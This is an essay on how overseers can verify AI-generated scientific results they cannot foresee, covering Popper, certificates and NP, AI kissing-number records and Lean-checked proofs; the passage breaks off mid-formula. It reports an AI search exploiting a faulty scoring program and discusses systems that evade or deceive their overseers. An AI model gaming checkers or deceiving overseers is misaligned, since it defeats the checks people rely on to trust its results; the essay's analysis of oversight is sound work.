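# Checking AI discoveries that nobody could have predicted

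## Why would anyone check a discovery instead of predicting it?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does scientific work, it can produce results that nobody had before, such as a proof, a molecule, an aircraft design or an explanation of some data. The person or body that must accept or reject each result is the *overseer*, who may be a laboratory head, a company, a journal or a regulator. Overseers of ordinary machines rely heavily on predicting what the machine should do. A lift inspector, for example, knows what a lift should do when a passenger presses a button, and compares that with what it does. An overseer cannot check a new theorem this way, because anyone who could predict the theorem would not need the AI system to find it.

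The overseer can still wait for the theorem and test it. Whether such tests can replace foresight here depends partly on how much foresight the overseer actually lacks, and discussions of that question usually start with an argument about history.

### Popper's argument

Karl Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, attacked what he called historicism, the view that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict history and that they can do so by finding its laws. He gave a short refutation of it in a preface he wrote in 1957.

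1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theoretical history modeled on theoretical physics, and that historicism fails. He thought that even people who see ideas as by-products of material conditions would have to accept his premise that the growth of knowledge influences history. So his argument depends almost entirely on the other premise, that we can't predict how knowledge will grow.

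He argues that if knowledge really grows, people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Popper called this reasoning sound but admitted that it was not a logical proof. He referred readers to his other work for the proof, which argues that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A predictor that tries will finish only after the result has arrived, too late to count as a prediction. Popper applied the same reasoning to societies of predictors that predict one another, and concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

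Much can still be predicted, because Popper says his argument only rules out predicting historical events to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Natural science mostly makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and human society is none of these things.

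The argument still allows people to predict that a problem will be solved, roughly when, or what general form the answer will take. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of television, which some people foresaw at the beginning of the twentieth century without any idea of how to build a set. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's later book *The Open Universe* under the same title in the London Review of Books, hoped to live to see the origin of life explained. Someone can expect such an explanation, and even predict its date, without knowing any part of it. An overseer may likewise have good reason to think that a system will settle a certain conjecture within the year, but have no idea what the proof will look like.

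Mises Wire also objects more directly that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people do not have now. It follows trivially that nobody has any of it now, but not that nobody can predict what people will later accept as knowledge. A successful prediction would just not count as "future knowledge." The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question if they don't know it. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

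The objection does seem to defeat the quick reason if that reason is meant as a proof. It doesn't affect Popper's separate argument about self-prediction. Maynard Smith's review accepts a modest form of that argument, that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. Richard McDonough holds that the larger argument refutes certain "scientific" versions of historicism, since advances that nobody could have foreseen might thwart any prediction of human development. In the Mises Wire essay, the critic grants that past knowledge has often taken everyone by surprise and would bet that unforeseen knowledge will go on shaping history. An overseer has reason to check discoveries even if predicting them is not logically impossible, because a system built to discover will probably sometimes find something the overseer did not foresee.

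### Predicting another mind

Popper's proof also doesn't quite fit the overseer's situation, because it concerns predicting one's own future results and the overseer wants to predict somebody else's. There are far fewer logical limits on that. A teacher who already knows a proof can predict what a bright student will find, and a faster computer could run a copy of the AI system and get the answer before the original does.

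Neither case helps an overseer much. The teacher foresees the result because she already has it. The faster computer in effect makes the discovery itself, a little earlier, and somebody must then decide whether to believe its result. If we treat the overseer and the system as a small society in Popper's sense, his argument implies that the pair cannot predict what it will come to know. So the argument does carry over to other minds, provided that the overseer lacks the knowledge in question and has no quicker route to it than the system has. That condition may well be false for a weak system, and logic alone cannot settle whether it holds, because that depends on who knows what.

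A different argument deals with other minds from the start. Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers a predictor P and a chooser C who has at least two options. He calls C *contrapredictive* if C cares more about proving P wrong than about which option C ends up with. In symbols,

$$u > \max_i \bar{u}_i - \min_i \bar{u}_i,$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the value to C of option $i$ when P has predicted it, and $u$ is the extra value to C of taking an option that P did not predict. Suppose that C also chooses rationally, knows what information P has, and has time to work out what follows from it. Now assume that this information correctly implies that C will take some particular option. C can draw the same inference, and will therefore take another option, which contradicts the assumption. Hence P's information implies either a false prediction or no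 prediction at all.

Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help P, because C never needed to hear it. Making a statistical prediction doesn't help either. If P infers that C will choose from the first half of the options 30% of the time, C can choose from that half 70% of the time. P can still be sure of vague predictions, such as that C will choose something, and Scriven observes that confidence in a prediction rises as its information content falls.

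This is not a general barrier to predicting AI systems. Scriven grants that people without the contrary motive are often predictable, even when they know the prediction, and a program that searches for proofs need not have a goal of surprising anyone. The theorem applies to a system whose goals favour evading the overseer and which knows all the data the overseer is using. An overseer with relevant data that the system doesn't know about may still be able to predict it. For a system without such goals, the obstacle is the one Popper described, which is that the overseer does not yet have the knowledge.

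### Surprise as part of the purpose

Some AI researchers regard unpredictability as a requirement rather than a defect that overseers must put up with. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, calls a system *open-ended* exactly when an observer finds its successive artifacts novel and can also learn from them. An artifact can be any output, such as a design, a theorem or a way of playing a game.

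The formal version works with prediction errors. At time $t$ the observer has seen every artifact up to that point and uses a statistical model to predict a later artifact $X_T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the loss, meaning how bad that prediction turns out to be. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

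No matter when the observer stops learning, some later artifact will be harder to predict than the one being considered. But any given future artifact becomes easier to predict as the observer studies more artifacts.

The two conditions, novelty and learnability, rule out different systems. A television showing random noise is learnable at first, but it offers nothing new once the observer has worked out the distribution of the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to new and unrelated distributions, every change may be novel, but studying the old channels doesn't help with the next. Whether a system meets the conditions also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable. An alien with vast aerospace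 knowledge, like the teacher who already knows the proof, would understand the designs but may find nothing new in them.

Their main real example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. During training, it found winning strategies with moves that human professionals would rarely make. People who studied its play improved their results against it, but further training still produced strategies that beat them. Open-endedness can run out, though. For AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

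The title's claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended is more contestable than the definition, but the argument here doesn't rely on it. Under the definition, the overseer's surprise is a measure of whether the system is doing its job. An overseer who insists on knowing the content of every output beforehand is in effect asking for a system that isn't open-ended for that overseer. Learnability weakens this point a little, because an attentive overseer gets better at predicting any particular output as it approaches. Whether the unpredictability makes such systems unsafe is a separate dispute.

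Results can be novel and learnable but still false. A system could meet both conditions by producing stranger and stranger false theorems in a style that a reader could gradually pick up. Some other criterion is therefore needed to separate the true results from the false ones.

### A test applied afterwards

The proposal is therefore to test a discovery once it exists instead of trying to predict its content. A *claim* is what the author of a result, human or machine, asserts. A *specification* states what a result must satisfy to be accepted, and the overseer sets it before running the check. *Checking*, or verification, is testing whether the result meets the specification. *Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a result or system is fit for a stated use.

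The discovery of Neptune, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts as a favourite example of Popper's, shows how a claim, its specification, the check and the resulting assurance differ. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newtonian mechanics said it should. Adams and Leverrier, working independently, assumed that the mechanics was correct and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the discrepancy. They claimed that a planet was there. A suitable specification would be that an astronomer who points a telescope at that place finds a planet. Galle checked at the Berlin observatory and found it. His observation gives very high assurance that the planet exists, but a good deal less that Newton's laws hold everywhere.

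A specification has the form "if the output passes this test, accept it," and Popper's argument doesn't rule out conditionals of this kind. The overseer has to know what would count as an answer, but not the answer itself. This requires a little foresight, sometimes more than the overseer has, but far less than predicting the result would.

Popper gave a reason to fix the specification beforehand. He held that observations support a theory only when they come from a real attempt to refute it, and that people must agree in advance on what would count as a refutation. He complained that psychoanalysis could accommodate any conceivable human behaviour, so no observation could refute it. Hughes and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their definition. They require the observer to choose the loss function without any knowledge of the system, because an observer who knew the system could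 choose a loss function that gave the verdict they wanted.

Not everyone accepts that it matters whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* quotes John Stuart Mill, who was surprised that scientific thinkers should lay much stress on successful prediction, and John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". They may be right that, logically, evidence bears on a hypothesis in the same way regardless of the order. But the overseer has a more practical worry, that someone who has already seen an attractive result can change the standard to fit it. Writing the standard down beforehand makes such a change visible.

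The proposal also relies on an old distinction between how people find an idea and how they justify it, which philosophers call the context of discovery and the context of justification. Popper left the origins of convictions to psychology and thought the theory of knowledge should deal with justification and validity. He quoted with approval Einstein's remark that scientists can reach the most general laws only by intuition, not by a logical path. If Popper is right, an overseer can test an AI system's conjecture without knowing anything about how the system arrived at it. Galle's observation would have counted for just as much if the coordinates had come to Leverrier in a dream, though it would not have shown whether his later dreams could be trusted.

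Popper argued that passing a test never establishes the truth of a general theory about the world. No number of observations can verify a statement about all cases, but a single genuine counter-instance falsifies it. A theory that survives severe tests is *corroborated*, and scientists may keep it provisionally as the best available. The severity of the test matters a great deal. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was highly improbable according to Newtonian physics, so the theory ran a real risk of being falsified when Eddington tested it in 1919.

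Failed tests are less decisive than this suggests. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would hardly have abandoned Newton's theory. They would have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. Popper allowed that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, because observers and instruments can be wrong. He also accepted that checking has to stop at some point, when the scientific community decides to accept a report of what happened. A jury similarly agrees on a verdict under clear rules and on the evidence before it, and a later court may overturn that verdict. An overseer who accepts an empirical result from an AI system is making the same kind of decision, and should be willing to reverse it.

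## When is checking a result easier than finding it?

Testing a discovery afterwards is a practical substitute for predicting it only if the test takes much less effort than the discovery did. Sometimes the difference is enormous. If someone publishes the product of two 1000-digit primes, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but anyone who is given them can multiply them and compare the result in a split second. The consultant John Cook uses this example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* and notes that the security of the internet depends on this difference in effort.

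The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between the effort needed to produce a correct result and the effort needed to confirm that it is correct. Its size depends on the problem and on what the checker receives along with the answer.

### Certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists study the gap between finding and checking with *decision problems*, which ask a yes-or-no question about each input. One version of factoring asks whether a number $N$ has a factor greater than 1 and no greater than some limit $k$. If the answer is yes, a checker who is given a factor in that range can confirm it by dividing $N$ by the factor. The factor is a *certificate*, which is extra evidence supplied with an answer so that a checker can confirm it without repeating the search.

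The class NP contains the decision problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, a problem $L$ is in NP if there is a polynomial $p$ and a fast checking program $V$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$x \in L \iff \exists w:\ |w| \le p(|x|)\ \text{ and }\ V(x,w)=1.$$

Here $w$ is the certificate, $|x|$ is the length of the input, and "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve fast without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. For the same reason, checking an answer to a question never has to be harder than answering it.

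Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof would have limited relevance to scientific discovery, because it would concern worst cases. It would show that for some problems in NP, every fast program fails on some inputs, but those inputs could be rare, and the ones scientists care about could be easy. A proof also wouldn't show that factoring is hard, since factoring could still be in P. An overseer therefore can't tell from the theory how much easier it is to check a result than to find it, and has to look at the particular problem.

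The definition of NP also guarantees certificates only for yes answers. Cook points out that it is typically easier to prove that a solution exists than to prove that none exists. Finding a solution proves that one exists, but someone who finds none may not have searched hard enough.

Some negative claims do have certificates, though these take more ingenuity. For example, a prime number $n$ has no factors other than 1 and itself. A Pratt certificate that $n$ is prime consists of a number $a$ and the prime factors $q$ of $n-1$. The checker confirms that $a^{n-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$, and that $a^{(n-1)/q}$ does not for any $q$. For $n=7$, we can use $a=3$ and the prime factors of 6, which are 2 and 3. Then $3^6=729$ leaves remainder 1, while $3^3=27$ leaves 6 and $3^2=9$ leaves 2, so 7 is prime. For large $n$, the certificate must also include certificates that each $q$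 is prime.

Some optimisation problems have certificates that prove no better solution exists. Suppose the task is to make $x+y$ as large as possible, subject to $2x+y\le 4$ and $x+2y\le 5$. The proposed solution is $x=1$ and $y=2$, for a total of 3. Adding the two constraints gives $3x+3y\le 9$, so $x+y$ can't exceed 3. The checker can confirm this without knowing how anyone found the solution. Cook says that for larger problems of this kind, a powerful computer might find the answer and a phone might verify it.

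### 593 spheres in 11 dimensions

The *kissing number* in dimension $d$ is the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch one central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the plane it is six, as you can see with coins. In 1694 Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed the three-dimensional case. Newton favoured 12 and Gregory suspected 13. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In every other dimension they have only upper and lower bounds, and the lower bounds come from explicit arrangements (*Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, 2026).

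In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced an arrangement of 593 outer spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain how it worked on kissing numbers. The programs it evolved were search methods, and each one's score was the score of the best arrangement it could find in a fixed time. They put the centre $c_i$ of each outer sphere at distance 2 from the origin and measured the total overlap,

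$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i<j}\max\bigl(0,\ 2-\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\bigr).$$

A loss of exactly zero means that the spheres fit. But computers usually round numbers, so a search often ends with a tiny positive loss, and somebody has to prove that a valid arrangement lies nearby.

Whole numbers avoid the rounding problem. *GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source system that took on the same problem, adopted what it describes as AlphaEvolve's integer lattice formulation. In such a formulation, a nonzero point $x_i$ with whole-number coordinates gives the direction of each outer sphere. The spheres fit if

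$$\min_{i\ne j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2\ \ge\ \max_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2.$$

To see why, take two of the points, $x$ and $y$, with $y$ at least as long as $x$. The test guarantees that $\lVert x-y\rVert^2\ge\lVert y\rVert^2$. Expanding the left side gives $2\,x\cdot y\le\lVert x\rVert^2\le\lVert x\rVert\lVert y\rVert$, so the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $y$ is at most $\tfrac12$ and the angle is at least 60 degrees. Two equal spheres that touch the central one overlap only if that angle is less than 60 degrees.

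The test is easy to try by hand in three dimensions. Reordering the coordinates of $(1,1,0)$ and changing their signs gives twelve points in all, each with squared length 2. The smallest squared distance among the 66 pairs is also 2, so twelve spheres fit.

For 593 points, the checker computes 593 squared lengths and $593\times592/2=175{,}528$ squared distances, then compares the smallest distance with the largest length. This takes about two million multiplications and no insight into why the points lie where they do. Anyone could have written this test before the arrangement existed, without knowing what it would look like.

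A pass shows that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but not that 594 spheres won't fit. In three dimensions, a person can check that twelve spheres fit in a few minutes, but according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), nobody proved that a thirteenth is impossible until 1953. Proofs of upper bounds need different methods. For example, Musin settled the four-dimensional case, where the answer is 24, by modifying a technique based on linear programming, the kind of optimisation in the example with $x+y$ above. Georgiev and colleagues had no framework for getting strong upper bounds from AlphaEvolve, and the best upper bound they list for 11 dimensions is 868.

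In fact, 594 spheres do fit. EinsteinArena is a public platform where AI agents submit solutions to open mathematical problems and discuss them with one another. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on the platform reached 594 and then 604, less than a year after AlphaEvolve's result. Yang and colleagues still gave 604 as the latest figure in late September 2026, so the true number is between 604 and 868.

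Even this simple checker had to be very precise. Bianchi and colleagues note that the difference between a valid and an invalid arrangement can be smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The arrangement that began the advance in April 2026 had slightly overlapping spheres, and Together AI had to make its checker more precise overnight to judge the attempts that followed. For 594 spheres, the agents reduced the overlap loss to about $10^{-50}$, which was still not zero. One agent then noticed that most of the inner products were very close to whole numbers and adjusted the arrangement to make them exactly whole numbers, which made it provably valid.

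A near miss does not count as a solution. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) describes 842 points in 12 dimensions whose largest inner product is about 0.5009, just over the limit of 0.5. Attempts to turn them into a valid arrangement have failed, so the paper claims only 841.

### Wei's account of verifiable tasks

The sphere problem is unusually easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how the effort of checking compares with the effort of solving. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other answers take far longer to check than to produce, such as an essay full of factual claims. Similarly, a diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population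 would take years.

Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases saves a programmer from reading every submitted program. An overseer can often do the same by writing a better specification before any results arrive.

His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

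- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing.

The sphere problem has all five if the search uses the overlap loss as its score. The loss shows whether a program is getting closer to a solution, which a pass-or-fail test could not show.

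Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The record supports the claim that easily obtained, reliable feedback helps training a great deal, but it doesn't show that ease of training is proportional to ease of verification, or that AI will solve every problem whose solution is easy to check. Factoring the product of two 1000-digit primes has the first four properties, but a wrong guess gives almost no hint of how far off it is. It is unclear whether this problem counts as "possible to solve", and therefore whether the law predicts that AI will solve it.

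The law also implies a risk for overseers. If training or search can optimise whatever a checker measures, it can also exploit the checker's mistakes. This happened in Georgiev and colleagues' first experiment with AlphaEvolve, on a problem about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. Their scoring program estimated integrals numerically, and the search kept finding highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the estimates were wrong. They would now restrict the search to simple step functions, for which this scoring is much safer.

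Wei also says that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, although it took a team of engineers years to build. This example is less clear than it looks, because a layperson can see that the photographs load but not whether a stranger can read her private messages.

### Is verification easier in general?

The trouble with the website suggests a broader objection, that verification is not easier than generation in general. The standard counterexample concerns computer programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since an empty program will do. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. Consider a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Deciding whether this program halts would require settling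 Goldbach's conjecture. Another counterexample uses numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. You can easily make one by multiplying two large primes, but it is hard to confirm that somebody else's number is of this kind without factoring it.

Both counterexamples compare different tasks, because the producer can choose any convenient instance but the checker must handle whatever instance it is given. If both must answer the same question about the same input, the checker can always use the producer's method. The example with two primes also stops being a counterexample if the overseer requires the producer to supply the primes as a certificate.

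Turing's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but an overseer doesn't need one. If she asks for a program that halts and receives the one about Goldbach's conjecture, she doesn't have to work out whether it halts. She can send it back and ask for one that obviously does, or for a proof to go with it. She might accept only programs with no loops and no parts that call themselves, since these always halt, even though this rule would reject many other programs that halt too.

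The reply works well when the overseer can tell which results are doubtful. It is much less convincing if the producer is trying to deceive her, or if a search produces misleading results without anyone intending it, as in the experiment with the integrals. A wrong result may then look obviously right, so she would have no reason to send it back. Asking again also gives the producer another chance to get past the same check.

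Supporters of the reply would answer that the overseer can use the gap between finding and checking a second time, by having another system look for flaws. It is hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but someone who finds one can usually demonstrate it with a working attack. This helps, but finding and repairing ten holes does not show that there isn't an eleventh. People seldom report flaws that nobody can confirm, but this is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because people would mostly fail to notice them.

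The counterexamples show that no checker can cope with everything, and the reply shows that an overseer who can refuse unclear results often doesn't need one that can. Neither settles how often a bad result will look clear. That probably depends largely on the kind of claim the overseer has to accept. When the claim is that something exists, such as an arrangement of 593 spheres or a hole in a program, the thing itself can serve as the certificate. A certificate may be very hard to find when the claim is that nothing of some kind exists, such as an arrangement of 869 spheres or any remaining hole. Popper saw the same asymmetry between refuting a general theory and proving one.

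### What the gap needs

Checking gives an overseer a substantial advantage over repeating the discovery when four conditions hold:

1. The overseer has fixed a specification before running the check.
2. The result comes with a certificate, or can serve as its own.
3. The checker has a low *false-positive rate*, meaning that it accepts a small share of wrong results, even after a search has optimised for passing.
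4. The overseer can afford to run the check on every result that matters.

It matters less if the checker also rejects some correct results, as long as the overseer can ask for others.

The amount of computation can become a problem even when the specification stays the same. Yang and colleagues used an AI research system called Qiushi Engine to find new lower bounds on the kissing number in nineteen different dimensions. Their arrangement in dimension 55 has 53,301,140 points, so comparing every pair would take about 1.4 quadrillion distance calculations. Instead, they use mathematical arguments about the highly regular lattices that the points come from to reduce the check to a finite set of facts, which programs check in exact arithmetic. This makes the computation manageable again, but someone now has to follow the arguments, which the test on 593 points did not require.

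Mathematics and parts of computer science come closest to meeting all four conditions. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank ways of verifying a result. Formal verifiers are at the top. They include proof assistants such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and definitions. Executable tests and physical experiments come next, and human judgment and a model's own opinion are near the bottom. Ding and colleagues find that the language-model systems with the clearest successes pair their search with an automatic checker, as AlphaEvolve does.

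The natural sciences have more trouble with the specification and with false positives. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out that these sciences have no agreed set of axioms from which a checker could derive a result, and that quantum mechanics and gravity are inconsistent with each other. Researchers have to rely on measurements, which can be wrong. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams claimed to have confirmed general relativity's prediction that gravity reddens light, but both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed. Later experiments corrected the mistake. Even so, Ding and colleagues regard a physical experiment as a stronger check than any available to a system that works only in software and judges its own output. ChemCrow is a chemistry agent, and its developers found that the language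 model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated them.

AI research often fails to meet these conditions, even though its experiments run on computers and other people could in principle inspect them. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, most of them in this field. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. Nine of the systems could run a full cycle of research and feed the results into the next round, but only one of those had external validation inside the cycle, and it predates language-model agents. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and the people classifying the systems agreed less about novelty checks and autonomy than about what each system had released.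 They suggest that released code often falls short of a certificate, because a reader who has the code but no record of the run may have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the code produced the reported result.

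## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A formal proof avoids this problem. It contains every step of the argument, so a proof assistant can check it from start to finish. Many recent AI results in mathematics use Lean as the proof assistant.

### How Lean checks a proof

Take a small theorem. If $x$ is a real number and $x\ge -1$, then $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0$. Someone could state and prove it in Lean like this:

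```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factored : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

Everything before `:= by` on the second line is the *formal statement*. It introduces a real number $x$, assumes that $-1\le x$, and asserts the inequality. Every symbol in it has an exact definition, which usually depends on other definitions. Most of these definitions come from Mathlib, a large shared library. For example, Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions.

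The other lines are instructions for building a proof. They factor the cubic into $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, then use the facts that a square is never negative and that $x+1$ isn't negative here. The command `ring` automatically proves algebraic identities, and `linarith` does the same for simple inequalities. Lean runs the instructions to produce a *proof term*, which records the whole argument down to the individual rules of logic.

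Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A fairly small program called the *kernel* checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type. It does this in the same way whether a person, the `ring` tactic or a language model produced the object. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) points out the advantage of separating an untrusted finder from a small trusted checker. A mistake in the finder can make the check fail, but it can't make a false statement pass.

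Every proof starts from assumptions. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. Roughly, they allow mathematicians to treat two statements as equal when each implies the other, to treat equivalent objects as equal, and to choose an element from any nonempty collection. A user can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step. Lean then prints a warning and continues as if the step were proved. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any use of `sorry`. Eigner and colleagues count a Lean result as a proof only if the list contains nothing beyond the three standard axioms.

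The formal statement is therefore the specification, and the proof term is the certificate. An overseer who relies on the verdict still has to trust that the axioms are consistent and that the kernel has no serious bugs. She can depend less on any one kernel by running the proof through several checkers. For example, in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected to the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a group of independent mathematicians announced a day later that multiple Lean checkers had verified every step.

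All of these checkers would accept the 17 million lines even if those lines proved something slightly different from the Riemann Hypothesis. The article overlooks this possibility when it concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. The risk is probably small here, because the formal statement takes only a few lines once someone has defined the function it is about, and many mathematicians can read it.

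### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that the solution breaks down after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it using an unreleased OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Using an AI system to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language such as Lean is called *autoformalisation*. Cook (2026), in *The part of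 Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, thought the formal proof deserved more attention than it was getting, because producing one had until very recently been "excruciatingly tedious".

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and the Lean code. Mathematicians found the paper very hard to read, but few thought the result was wrong. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve, said that the code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree on this basis that the proof was correct. So in the first weeks, nearly all of the confidence in the proof came from Lean.

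Some people questioned whether OpenAI had proved the theorem that mathematicians wanted. The official description of the problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them qualifies for the prize. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the two in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A fluid that breaks down under an outside force might not break down without one. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, according to Understanding AI. Lean can't settle whether a statement was the right one to prove, because it only checks whether the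 statement follows from the axioms.

### Where the paper and the code differ

In October 2026, three mathematicians compared OpenAI's paper with its code. Their paper, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), reports two places where the written proof and the Lean proof do not match.

The simpler mismatch is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions on a square whose opposite edges are joined, and an operator $N$ that measures how fast a function changes in the fixed direction $v=(\sqrt2-1,\,1)$. Given a smooth function $F$ with average zero, the lemma bounds the solution $\varphi=N^{-1}F$ of the equation $N\varphi=F$. The written bound and the closest one in the Lean code are

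$$\text{paper: } \lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m}\le C_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}},\qquad \text{Lean: } \lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m}\le K_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+5}}.$$

Here $\lVert G\rVert_{C^r}$ is the largest size reached by $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$. The written lemma controls $m$ derivatives of the solution with $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, but the Lean version needs $m+5$, so it is a weaker result.

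To see where the numbers come from, split $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$ that is a pair of whole numbers. If $r$ derivatives of $F$ are bounded, the wave with frequency $k$ has size at most about $(1+|k|)^{-r}$. Solving the equation involves dividing by $v\cdot k$, which can be as small as about $1/(1+|k|)$, so this costs one power of $1+|k|$. Taking $m$ derivatives of the solution costs $m$ more. The bound then depends on whether the sum

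$$\sum_k (1+|k|)^{\,m+1-r}$$

is finite. With $r=m+4$ the exponent is $-3$, and with $r=m+5$ it is $-4$. In two dimensions any exponent below $-2$ is enough, so both bounds look reasonable. The Lean proof simply uses a cruder one. Bastounis and colleagues found the same requirement of five extra derivatives elsewhere in the code.

The other mismatch goes deeper. Bound (10.19) in the paper is a step towards showing that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. It limits an integral that involves the difference in velocity, $w$, and the difference in pressure between the two solutions, using a smooth cutoff at distance $R$. The written limit is

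$$\frac{C_T}{R}\Bigl[(B_R+1)B_R^{1/2}+R^{-3/4}B_R^{3/4}\Bigr],$$

and the limit in the Lean code is

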